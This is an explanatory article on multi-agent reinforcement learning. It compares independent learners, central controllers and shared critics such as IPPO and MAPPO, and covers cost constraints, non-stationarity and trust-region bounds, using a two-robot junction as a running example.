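# Independent learners and joint policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: local reward, local cost and team safety

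## What independent learners and joint policies are

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, like robots in a warehouse or cars on a road, and each agent's actions affect the conditions the others face.

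An independent learner trains alone, from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. At the other extreme, one program learns to control the whole group. Much of current practice falls between the two. The choice of approach affects both how much reward the group collects and how safe it is, since some accidents, most obviously collisions, depend on what several agents do at the same moment.

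### Two robots at a junction

Two robots reach a junction from different corridors. Each chooses Wait or Go without knowing what the other will choose. If exactly one robot goes, it crosses and earns a reward of 1. If both go, they collide and earn nothing. If both wait, nothing happens. The robots make deliveries all day, so this encounter happens repeatedly.

The standard model for this is a Markov game. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s$, which includes where the robots are, how full their batteries are, and whether a person is standing in the crossing. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a^i$, and the list of all actions, $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$, is the joint action. The junction has four joint actions: (Wait, Wait), (Wait, Go), (Go, Wait) and (Go, Go). The state and joint action determine each agent's reward $r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ and the probability of each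 possible next state.

Agents seldom see the whole state. Each receives an observation $o^i$, which for a robot may be a camera picture of its own corridor but not the other. A single picture can leave out something the robot saw a moment ago, so remembering earlier observations often helps. Amato (2024) warns in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. In the formulas below, $o^i$ stands for all the information the agent has, including its memory.

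An individual policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation. The usual measure of its success is the expected discounted return,

$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r^i_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crossing now is worth 1 and a crossing two steps later 0.81. The return of one agent depends on the policies of all of them. A robot that always goes does very well beside one that always waits, and crashes every time beside a copy of itself.

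So far, each robot receives a local reward for its own crossing. A designer can instead use a team reward, which gives both robots 1 whenever either crosses. This makes the problem fully cooperative. Under local rewards, the robots' interests can conflict, because each gets a reward only if it is the one that crosses.

### What "joint" refers to

The literature uses the word "joint" for three arrangements that behave quite differently.

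The most literal kind of joint policy is a central controller, a single policy $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid o^1, \dots, o^n)$ that reads every agent's observation and picks the joint action. It can correlate the agents' choices. At the junction it might toss a coin between (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go), so that each robot goes half the time, the two never collide, and one of them crosses at every encounter. Any single-agent learning method can train such a controller. However, the number of joint actions grows quickly, from 4 with two robots to 1,024 with ten, and the controller needs everyone's observations for as long as the system runs. It also needs a single number to maximise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, notes that no such number may exist when the agents' interests differ.

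A product policy is more limited. It consists of separate individual policies, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid o^1, \dots, o^n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i).$$

Training may optimise all the agents' policies together against one objective, but each agent still draws its own action. If each robot independently goes with probability one half, as often as under the coin-tossing controller, they collide in a quarter of encounters, both wait in another quarter, and one crosses in only the remaining half. With fixed roles, where one robot always goes and the other always waits, the team gets as much reward as it does under the controller, but one robot never gets across. Without a common signal, the robots cannot take turns at random and still avoid collisions.

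Even selfish agents can gain from correlating their actions. *Reinforcement Learning* works through the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either stays on course or swerves. Each driver gets 0 if both stay and 6 if both swerve. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. When the drivers randomise independently, the only equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither can improve on alone) is for each to stay with probability one third, which gives each driver about 4.67 on average. If a central recommender instead picks among the three outcomes without a crash with equal probability, each driver averages 5, and neither gains by disobeying it.

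How much worse a product policy does than a central one depends on what each agent can observe. Amato points out that if all the agents see the full state and share one reward, a deterministic central policy splits up trivially, because each agent can look up its own part of the joint action. This may not work when agents have private information. Suppose that the team does best when the robot with the emptier battery crosses first, and each robot can read only its own battery. A central controller can compare the two levels, but no product policy can, however it is trained. The difference is easy to miss because many authors, including Amato, write "joint policy" for what is strictly a product policy. In the wider sense, a joint policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to joint actions, whether or not the agents' actions are correlated.

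The remaining arrangement keeps individual policies and shares only a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that the training procedure uses to judge actions. Since only training needs the critic, it can take in information that the agents will not have during execution. This is the main example of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Amato defines CTDE broadly, to cover any information or coordination that is present in training but missing in execution.

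Agents trained with a shared critic remain separate controllers. As Amato stresses, the critic estimates the value of the current set of individual policies, and after training each robot still draws its own action from its own observation. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) analysed shared and separate critics formally, then compared them in a wide set of environments, and concluded that each design has its own advantages and drawbacks.

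### PPO and its two multi-agent versions

Much of the evidence on independent learning comes from variants of one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like other policy-gradient methods, PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, that is, if the action turned out better than the policy's average in that state. The danger is overshooting. A batch of experience describes the old policy, and a large step based on it can ruin the new one. Older methods therefore impose a trust region, an explicit bound on how far the policy may move in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the bound with something simpler. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action taken, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of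 the policy network, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a robot chose Go with an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1, raising the probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2, and raising it further does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −1 and the probability has risen to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped value, −1.2, and the unclipped value, −1.4, so the full penalty applies. Clipping discourages large policy changes but does not prevent them. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman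 and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

The advantage estimate comes from the critic. In its shortest form it is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of where the agent now stands, minus the value of where it stood before. Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differ in what the critic sees when it makes this estimate:

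$$\text{IPPO:}\quad \hat{A}^i_t = r^i_t + \gamma V^i(o^i_{t+1}) - V^i(o^i_t)$$

$$\text{MAPPO:}\quad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's value estimate and $r_t$ without an index is the team reward. Each agent then maximises the clipped objective with its own ratio, $\rho^i_t = \pi^i_\theta(a^i_t \mid o^i_t) / \pi^i_{\text{old}}(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)$:

$$L^i_{\text{IPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho^i_t \hat{A}^i_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho^i_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}^i_t\big)\big]$$

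$$L^i_{\text{MAPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho^i_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho^i_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

The policies in both methods have the same form and use the same local information. The methods are the same when every agent's observation already contains the full state, as in the football simulations in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021).

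The whole state may not include everything a MAPPO critic needs. Amato objects to critics that receive only the state. Suppose a robot has just heard another approach, and the state records positions but not what each robot has heard. A state-only critic gives the same value whether or not the robot heard anything. That value averages over the two cases, so it is inaccurate for both. A critic that receives both the state and the agent's history avoids this bias. Yu and colleagues found something similar in practice. On the harder maps in a set of combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, a critic did better with the global state and the agent's own observation than with the global state alone.

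In the experiments that introduced IPPO, agents shared a reward and network parameters, although the name suggests that they learn in complete separation. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, included a local reward in their formula but used the team reward for it. All units used the same policy network and critic network, which were trained on data from every unit. Yu and colleagues also gave all agents a common reward, in both their IPPO and MAPPO runs, and shared parameters in every task except one, where the agents' observations or actions differed. Amato counts this form of IPPO as CTDE because shared networks require a common training phase.

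IPPO's good scores in these tests are therefore evidence about local critics under a team reward, not about agents that train separately, each on its own reward, even though both go by the same name.

| Method | What learns | Information in training | Information in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single central learner | One policy over joint actions | All observations, team reward | All observations |
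| MAPPO | Individual policies, shared critic | Policies: own observation. Critic: whole state, team reward | Own observation |
| IPPO as first tested | Individual policies and local critics, on shared networks | Own observation, team reward, and other agents' data through the shared networks | Own observation |
| IPPO with full separation | One policy and one critic per agent | Own observation and own reward | Own observation |

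Learning is also harder for an agent when other agents are learning too, because their policies keep changing and so its environment appears to change. This is called non-stationarity.

### Costs and limits

Safety usually enters as a second signal. Besides rewards, the environment issues costs, and the designer sets a limit on their expected discounted total. For a cost $c$ and a limit $d$, the constraint is

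$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A constrained Markov decision process models the single-agent case, and a constrained Markov game extends it to several agents.

Costs differ in which actions they depend on. An own-action cost $c^i(s, a^i)$ depends on the state and one agent's action. For example, a robot incurs one by entering the junction while a person stands there. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used set of test environments, on a model with a shared reward, own-action costs and a separate limit for each agent. A joint cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$, such as the cost of a collision, depends on several agents' actions together. An agent does not fully control even its own-action cost, because the other agents influence which states occur.

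*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety requirements cannot be split into own-action costs for each agent, and gives collision avoidance as an example. The collision cost at the junction, which is 1 for (Go, Go) and 0 otherwise, cannot be split this way. Suppose that each robot's share depended only on its own action and that the two shares always added up to the collision cost. The totals for (Go, Go) and (Wait, Wait) would then add up to 1, and the totals for (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go) would add up to 0. But both sums contain the same four shares, so they would have to be equal.

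An individual constraint caps one agent's expected total cost, and a team constraint caps the whole team's. An agent can check a constraint on its own cost from its own records, but checking a team constraint requires adding up costs across agents or observing the joint cost directly.

### Putting a price on cost

The commonest way to train under a limit is the Lagrange multiplier method. It attaches a price $\lambda \ge 0$ to the cost and lets the agent maximise reward minus priced cost, $r - \lambda c$, while a second rule adjusts the price:

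$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls while there is room to spare.

To apply the method to the junction, consider a single encounter in which both robots run the same policy, Go with probability $p$. The chance that exactly one crosses is $2p(1-p)$, and the chance of a collision is $p^2$. With no limit, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, which yields half a crossing per encounter and a collision in one encounter out of four. Suppose the expected number of collisions per encounter is limited to 0.04. For a given penalty $\lambda$ per collision, the robots maximise $2p(1-p) - \lambda p^2$ by choosing $p = 1/(2+\lambda)$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 10, the first update raises the penalty to 2.1, which lowers $p$ to about 0.24 and the collision rate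 to about 0.06. This is still above the limit, so the penalty keeps rising towards 3. At $\lambda = 3$, $p = 0.2$ and the robots meet the limit exactly, with 0.32 crossings per encounter. A central controller that tossed a coin to choose which robot goes would achieve one crossing per encounter with no collisions, so much of the team's shortfall comes from independent choice rather than the safety limit.

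For a single agent with finitely many states and actions, theory shows that under mild conditions the right penalty weight on cost leads to the best feasible policy, or to a mixture of policies that is feasible and best. The same holds for a central controller, which is a single agent with many actions. This guarantee does not carry over to product policies, because mixing two of them generally produces correlated choices, which no product policy can reproduce.

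### Meanings of "safe"

Authors who call a learned policy safe may have quite different achievements in mind.

The weakest form of safety requires only that expected cost be under the limit once training has finished, which is what the multiplier method aims for. During training, the policy can break the limit for a long time, as the robots did while the multiplier was rising. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a multiplier that starts too high slows learning. Even the finished policy may do harm, because the limit applies to an average. At 0.04 collisions per encounter, a policy causes forty collisions in a thousand encounters on average and is still feasible.

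A stricter standard requires the expected cost to stay under the limit at every update. Constrained policy optimisation, a trust-region method for single agents, comes close. If the current policy is feasible, the next one satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. The extra term can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$ it comes to about 140, whereas a cost between 0 and 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. At such settings the formula guarantees nothing, and any confidence in the method has to come from how it performs in tests.

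The strictest standard allows no violations during or after training. Setting the limit to zero and relying on the multiplier $\lambda$ will not achieve this at the junction, since $1/(2+\lambda)$ stays above zero for every finite $\lambda$. Designers who need this guarantee usually add a shield, a separate mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is dangerous. A shield requires information that the learner may lack, such as a model of the environment or a list of forbidden situations. For a joint cost, it must also consider more than one agent. For example, an interlock at the junction can hold one robot back only if it can detect that the other is about to go.

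## What theory says about agents that learn at the same time

Single-agent reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment follows the same rules throughout training. For an independent learner, those rules appear to change whenever the other agents update their policies. A short formula describes this change and helps explain what a central learner avoids, what a shared critic cannot fix, and why larger teams need smaller updates.

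### What one agent experiences

Suppose for simplicity that every agent sees the whole state. Let $a^{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability of those actions under the others' current policies. Agent $i$ chooses only $a^i$, so the transitions and rewards it experiences are averages over what the others might do:

$$P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

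$$R^i(s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; r^i(s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

While the other policies stay fixed, these two functions define an ordinary single-agent problem, and single-agent methods work on it as usual. When the others move to new policies $\tilde\pi^{-i}$, the apparent reward changes by

$$\sum_{a^{-i}} \big[\tilde\pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s) - \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\big]\; r^i(s, a^i, a^{-i}),$$

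and the apparent transition probabilities change in the same way, although $P$ and $r^i$ themselves are the same as before. When agents see only part of the state, the average also covers the hidden state and whatever the other agents have observed, given agent $i$'s own history. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's apparent reward in this more general form.

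To see the effect at the junction, put collisions into the reward. A robot that crosses alone now earns 1, a collision gives each robot −10, and waiting earns nothing. If the other robot goes with probability $q$, Go is worth

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-10) = 1 - 11q.$$

That is 0.45 at $q = 0.05$ and −1.2 at $q = 0.2$. A robot does best by always going when $q$ is below 1/11, or about 0.09, and by always waiting when $q$ is above it. The transitions also change with $q$. If a collision blocks the junction until someone clears it, Go leads to a blocked junction with probability $q$.

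Both robots now learn, each starting from a 0.05 probability of going. Each estimates that Go earns 0.45 on average and raises its probability to 0.2. If only one robot did this, its average reward per encounter would rise from 0.0225 to 0.09. Because both do it, each averages −0.24. Each robot's estimate was correct for its partner's earlier behavior, but the partner has since changed.

Smaller steps would not have helped here. At this starting point, a robot's reward rises at a rate of 0.45 with its own probability of going and falls at a rate of 0.55 with the other robot's. If both probabilities increase by the same tiny amount, both robots' rewards fall. This result depends on the reward being local, as the analysis of team rewards below shows.

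Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have updated theirs, and that its record of past interactions mixes data from many different joint policies, which makes it hard to work out what the others are doing now. Pritz and Leung (2025) note in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold when the other agents keep changing their policies. Independent learners may still settle on good policies, but the single-agent proofs do not guarantee that they will.

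The size of the disturbance depends on how much the other agents change their policies. A standard measure of the distance between two policies in a state is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. When the others update once, an agent's apparent reward can change by at most the range of possible rewards times the total variation between their old and new joint policies. At the junction, a change from $q = 0.05$ to $q = 0.2$ has a total variation of 0.15 and changes the value of Go by $11 \times 0.15 = 1.65$, which is the maximum.

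The effect can build up over many steps, because altered transitions lead the agent into different states. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on how much one group's policy changes can alter the total return of the other agents. The bound grows with the size of the rewards, the size of the policy change, and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It describes the worst case, and real effects may be far smaller.

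I2Q, a method by Jiang and Lu that Pritz and Leung extend, gives independent learners a stable problem by having each agent learn as if the others always gave the best possible response to its action. That response depends on the environment and not on anyone's current policy, so the transitions each agent assumes stay fixed. Agents can learn these transitions from experience that changes as the others learn, because the method first assigns values to moves between states, regardless of which agents caused them.

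The convergence proof for I2Q requires a team reward, a deterministic environment, and agents that all observe the same state. Pritz and Leung relax the last condition by using true states to train a model that infers the state from each agent's history. Even when the learning problem stays fixed, the agents may fail to coordinate. If two robots share a team reward of 1 for a crossing, Go is worth 1 to each robot assuming its ideal partner waits, and Wait is worth 1 assuming its ideal partner goes. Both values are correct, but the robots cannot tell from them which one should go.

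### What a central learner gains and gives up

A central controller chooses the whole joint action, so its transitions follow the true function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, with no averaging over other agents' choices. Its environment contains no other learners, so the single-agent guarantees apply again, but the problem it must solve is much larger.

With five actions per agent, the number of joint actions grows from 25 for two agents to about 9.8 million for ten. A neural network need not be trained on all of them, but it must then generalise from a tiny fraction. Duan and colleagues note that this growth makes policies take more computation to evaluate and value estimates less accurate, including when only the critic is centralised.

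The controller also finds it harder to work out which actions helped, a problem known as credit assignment. If twenty robots are at ten junctions and the team reward is the number of crossings, the controller issues twenty commands and receives a single number. To judge whether it should have sent the seventh robot, it has to separate that robot's effect from what happened at the nine other junctions. Independent learners that share a team reward have the same problem, but a local reward removes most of it.

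A central learner also faces shifting data, because its batch of experience comes from the old policy and the new policy will visit different states. If the robots wait less at the first junction, for instance, they will reach the second at different times and meet different traffic. But the central learner's own update causes all of this shift, and it can measure and limit that update, whereas an independent learner can limit only the part of the shift that it causes.

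### Why a shared critic does not stop the problem from moving

Training separate policies with a shared critic is a form of centralised training, which Pritz and Leung describe as a way of addressing non-stationarity. It helps the critic, but the policies, called actors, still face a changing problem.

A critic that has learned the junction perfectly assigns fixed values of 1 to a lone crossing and −10 to a collision. Robot 1 still cannot choose Robot 2's action, so the average value of Robot 1's Go depends on how often Robot 2 goes. That average is 0.45 when Robot 2 goes with probability 0.05, and −1.2 when the probability is 0.2. Robot 1's best policy therefore changes just as it would with a local critic.

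In problems with many steps, the critic estimates the return of the current policies, so its estimates also go partly out of date whenever any agent updates. Lyu and colleagues made this point in their 2021 comparison of critics, though they expected a central critic to handle this better because it does not have to average over unseen actions. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) even classifies MAPPO as an independent algorithm, because its critic depends on joint observations but not on joint actions.

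### When local and central critics give the same update

Lyu and colleagues proved a stronger result: under certain conditions, local and central critics push the actors in exactly the same direction on average. Let $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected team return when the agents have histories $\mathbf{h}$ and take joint action $\mathbf{a}$. This is what a central critic learns. A local critic sees only $h^i$ and $a^i$, and after enough training it converges to the average of the central values over everything it cannot see:

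$$Q^i(h^i, a^i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \,\big|\, h^i, a^i\,\big].$$

A policy-gradient update multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$, the direction that makes the agent's action more likely. This direction depends only on the agent's own history and action. It therefore makes no difference whether the averaging over the others happens inside the critic or across many updates:

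$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^i(h^i, a^i)\,\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)\big].$$

The Climb Game, a standard test of coordination, illustrates the consequence. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Agent 1: X | Agent 1: Y | Agent 1: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
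| **Agent 2: Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome, worth 11, is for both agents to play X. But if Agent 2 chooses at random, Agent 1 averages −6.3 with X, −7.7 with Y and 3.7 with Z. Z also looks best to Agent 2, so both agents drift away from X. A central critic quickly learns the value of (X, X), but Agent 1's updates still average over what Agent 2 actually plays, which leaves X at −6.3. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times. With either kind of critic, the agents settled on (Z, Z), worth 5, while a central controller always found (X, X).

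The equality holds under demanding assumptions. Both critics must have converged to the true values of the current policies, which in effect means that the policies stay fixed until the critics converge. This assumption removes much of the non-stationarity that makes critics hard to train. The agents must also share one reward. A critic trained on a robot's local reward estimates a different quantity from one trained on the team's reward, and the theorem does not show that the two are equal.

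The central critic must also receive the agents' histories as input. The 2021 proof used histories of fixed length and assumed that they occur with stable frequencies. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues replaced that assumption with discounted visit frequencies, which are closer to standard practice, and extended the analysis to critics that see only the state. When agents have partial information, the bias of such a critic has no upper limit, and the convergence guarantee no longer holds. The bias matters most in tasks where agents must act to gather information. Lyu and colleagues note that it often goes unnoticed in popular benchmarks because the agents have little to find out.

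Local and central critics can produce the same average update even when their individual updates differ widely. With $q = 0.05$, a converged local critic always values Go at 0.45. A central critic that sees both actions values it at 1 in 95% of cases and −10 in the other 5%, which gives the same average but a standard deviation of about 2.4. The 2021 paper proves that a central critic never reduces the variance of the policy update and may increase it, and that the largest possible increase grows with the number of agents.

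In practice, choosing between a local and a central critic is a trade-off. A local critic learns from noisy targets, and its estimates tend to lag behind the other agents' changes, so its updates are steadier but more biased. A central critic can learn more accurate values, but it passes the randomness of the other agents' choices on to the actors. The theory does not favour either design in general.

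Corrado and Hanna identify a further risk, that agents can move towards the worse action because of the joint actions they happen to sample, even when their average update favours the better one. In their example, two agents choose A or B. Both get 12 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so on average both agents should move towards A. But suppose that in four rounds Agent 1 plays A, B, A, B while Agent 2 plays B, A, B, A. Each has played both actions equally often, as its policy prescribes, but has seen A earn 0 and B earn 6, so both move towards B.

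No agent can detect this from its own action counts, because the error lies in how the agents' actions happened to combine. Corrado and Hanna address this by having a central policy choose the joint actions during data collection, favouring combinations that have come up too rarely, while the agents still update separately. In their tests this raised the probability of reaching the best joint policy by 10% to 20%. The central policy becomes harder to use as the team grows, because it has to track joint actions.

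### Limiting the whole team's movement

If the others' updates cause the trouble, limiting those updates should reduce it. PPO already discourages large changes by clipping each probability ratio. IPPO and MAPPO clip each agent's ratio separately, but the single-agent theory behind PPO, applied to a team, concerns the ratio for the joint action, which is the product of the individual ones:

$$\frac{\tilde\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o})}{\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o})} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\tilde\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}.$$

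With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, an agent can gain from raising its ratio as far as 1.2. If ten agents all do so, the joint ratio is $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$. With 27 agents, some joint actions become about 137 times as likely as they were in the data, even though each agent has made only a modest change.

In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023) aim to explain why separate clipping nonetheless works well. They first split the shift in one agent's transitions into an endogenous part, which comes from the agent's own policy change, and an exogenous part, which comes from the other agents' changes.

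At the junction, the probability that an encounter ends in a collision is the product of the two robots' probabilities of going. When both rise from 0.05 to 0.2, the collision probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.04. If Robot 1 changes first, its change adds $0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.0075$, and Robot 2's change then adds $0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$. With more agents, replacing the old policies one at a time gives shifts that add up to the total. Single-agent theory covers only the endogenous part, the shift from the agent's own change, because it assumes that nothing else changes.

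Sun and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the improvement in agent $i$'s return:

$$J(\tilde\pi^i) - J(\pi^i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j \;-\; \frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the sum of all the agents' average policy changes, measured in total variation, and $\xi$ is the largest possible size of an advantage. Each $U_j$ is a surrogate gain, an estimate from the old data of how much agent $j$'s change will help. It weights the advantage of each action by the change in that action's probability. The subtracted term is a penalty for using old data. Sun and colleagues conclude that if $\alpha$ is small enough, raising the surrogate gains will raise the return.

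The formula does not support that conclusion at the discount factors people normally use. A policy change with total variation $\alpha_j$ shifts action probabilities by $2\alpha_j$ in all, counting increases and decreases, and no advantage exceeds $\xi$. The gain $U_j$ is therefore at most $2\xi\alpha_j$, and all the gains together come to at most $2\xi\alpha$. For the bound to be positive, this maximum must exceed the penalty:

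$$2\xi\alpha > \frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma < \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

For two agents, the discount factor would have to be below one third, but typical values are between 0.9 and 0.999. Reducing the step size $\alpha$ does not help, because it cancels from both sides.

| Agents | Joint ratio when each agent's ratio is 1.2 | Individual ratio that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 | Discount factor needed for a positive bound | Penalty relative to largest possible gain, at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
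|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.095 | below 0.333 | 198 times |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.018 | below 0.091 | 990 times |
| 27 | 137 | 1.007 | below 0.036 | 2,673 times |

The single-agent theorem avoids this problem because its penalty is quadratic:

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\,U \;-\; \frac{4\gamma\xi\alpha^2}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $U$ is the single agent's surrogate gain, and $\alpha$ is now its largest policy change in any state. Halving the update roughly halves the gain but quarters the penalty. As long as some improvement is available, a small enough step therefore guarantees progress. The step may have to be very small, however. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even with the largest conceivable gain, $\alpha$ must stay below about 0.005.

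The difference arises late in Sun and colleagues' proof. The penalty accounts for an error equal to the change in state frequencies multiplied by the advantage-weighted change in the policies within each state. Both factors shrink as the update gets smaller, so their product should shrink quadratically, but the proof replaces the second factor with the constant $\xi$, which leaves a linear penalty. The surrogate gains also evaluate every agent's policy on agent $i$'s own observations and actions, which makes sense only if the agents are interchangeable.

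With a team reward, treating the whole team as a single agent gives a better guarantee. The total variation between two product policies is at most the sum of the individual agents' changes, so the quadratic theorem applies with $\alpha$ replaced by the sum of each agent's largest change in any state. If the team's total change is limited to 0.005, each of ten agents can change by up to 0.0005. This supports Sun and colleagues' advice to divide a fixed limit among the agents. They show that keeping an agent's ratio between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$ keeps its total variation below $\epsilon$, so a team limit of $\delta$ suggests $\epsilon = \delta/n$ for each of $n$ agents.

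The settings people use are much looser than the theory requires. Ten agents with $\epsilon = 0.1$ have a combined limit of 1, about 200 times what the quadratic theorem permits at $\gamma = 0.99$, and clipping does not strictly enforce even that limit. The case for scaling the clip to the number of agents therefore rests mainly on experiments, including Sun and colleagues' own in StarCraft II. Someone also has to set the rule for the whole team, because limiting one agent's policy changes does not protect it from large changes by its partners.

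### Updating one agent at a time

Even when the total change is limited, separate agents still have to find updates that work well together. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and learns only the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is initially −0.0625.

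Agent 2's number is usually positive, so Agent 1 should raise its mean. Agent 1's number is usually negative, so Agent 2 should lower its mean. The trust region in the example lets each mean move by up to 1. If only Agent 1 takes the full step, to 0.75, the expected reward rises to about 0.19. The reward rises to the same value if only Agent 2 takes the full step, to −0.75. If both agents take the full step, the expected reward falls to −0.56.

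Because the reward is shared, the return would have improved if both agents had taken shorter steps, of less than 0.5 each. At the junction, where rewards were local, simultaneous steps of any size made both robots worse off. But short steps make learning slow, so Kuba and colleagues propose that the agents update in turn. Once Agent 1 has moved to 0.75, Agent 2 can take this into account and raise its own mean to 1.25, which brings the expected reward to 0.94.

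Their method relies on a result called the advantage decomposition. Put the agents in any order. The advantage of a joint action then equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^{m}\big(s,\; a^{1}, \dots, a^{m-1},\; a^{m}\big).$$

Each term measures how much the expected return changes when one more agent's action becomes known, averaging over the remaining agents' actions. The intermediate values cancel when the terms are added, so the result holds for any game with a shared reward.

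To check this at the junction, suppose the team earns 1 for a lone crossing and −10 for a collision, and each robot goes with probability 0.05. The team then averages 0.07 per encounter. If Robot 1 goes, the average rises to 0.45, so its Go has an advantage of 0.38. Given that Robot 1 goes, Robot 2's Wait has an advantage of 0.55 and its Go has an advantage of −10.45. The advantages for (Go, Wait) add up to 0.93, which equals the reward of 1 minus the average of 0.07. If Robot 2's Go were judged without regard to Robot 1's action, it would also have an advantage of 0.38, and both robots would go more often.

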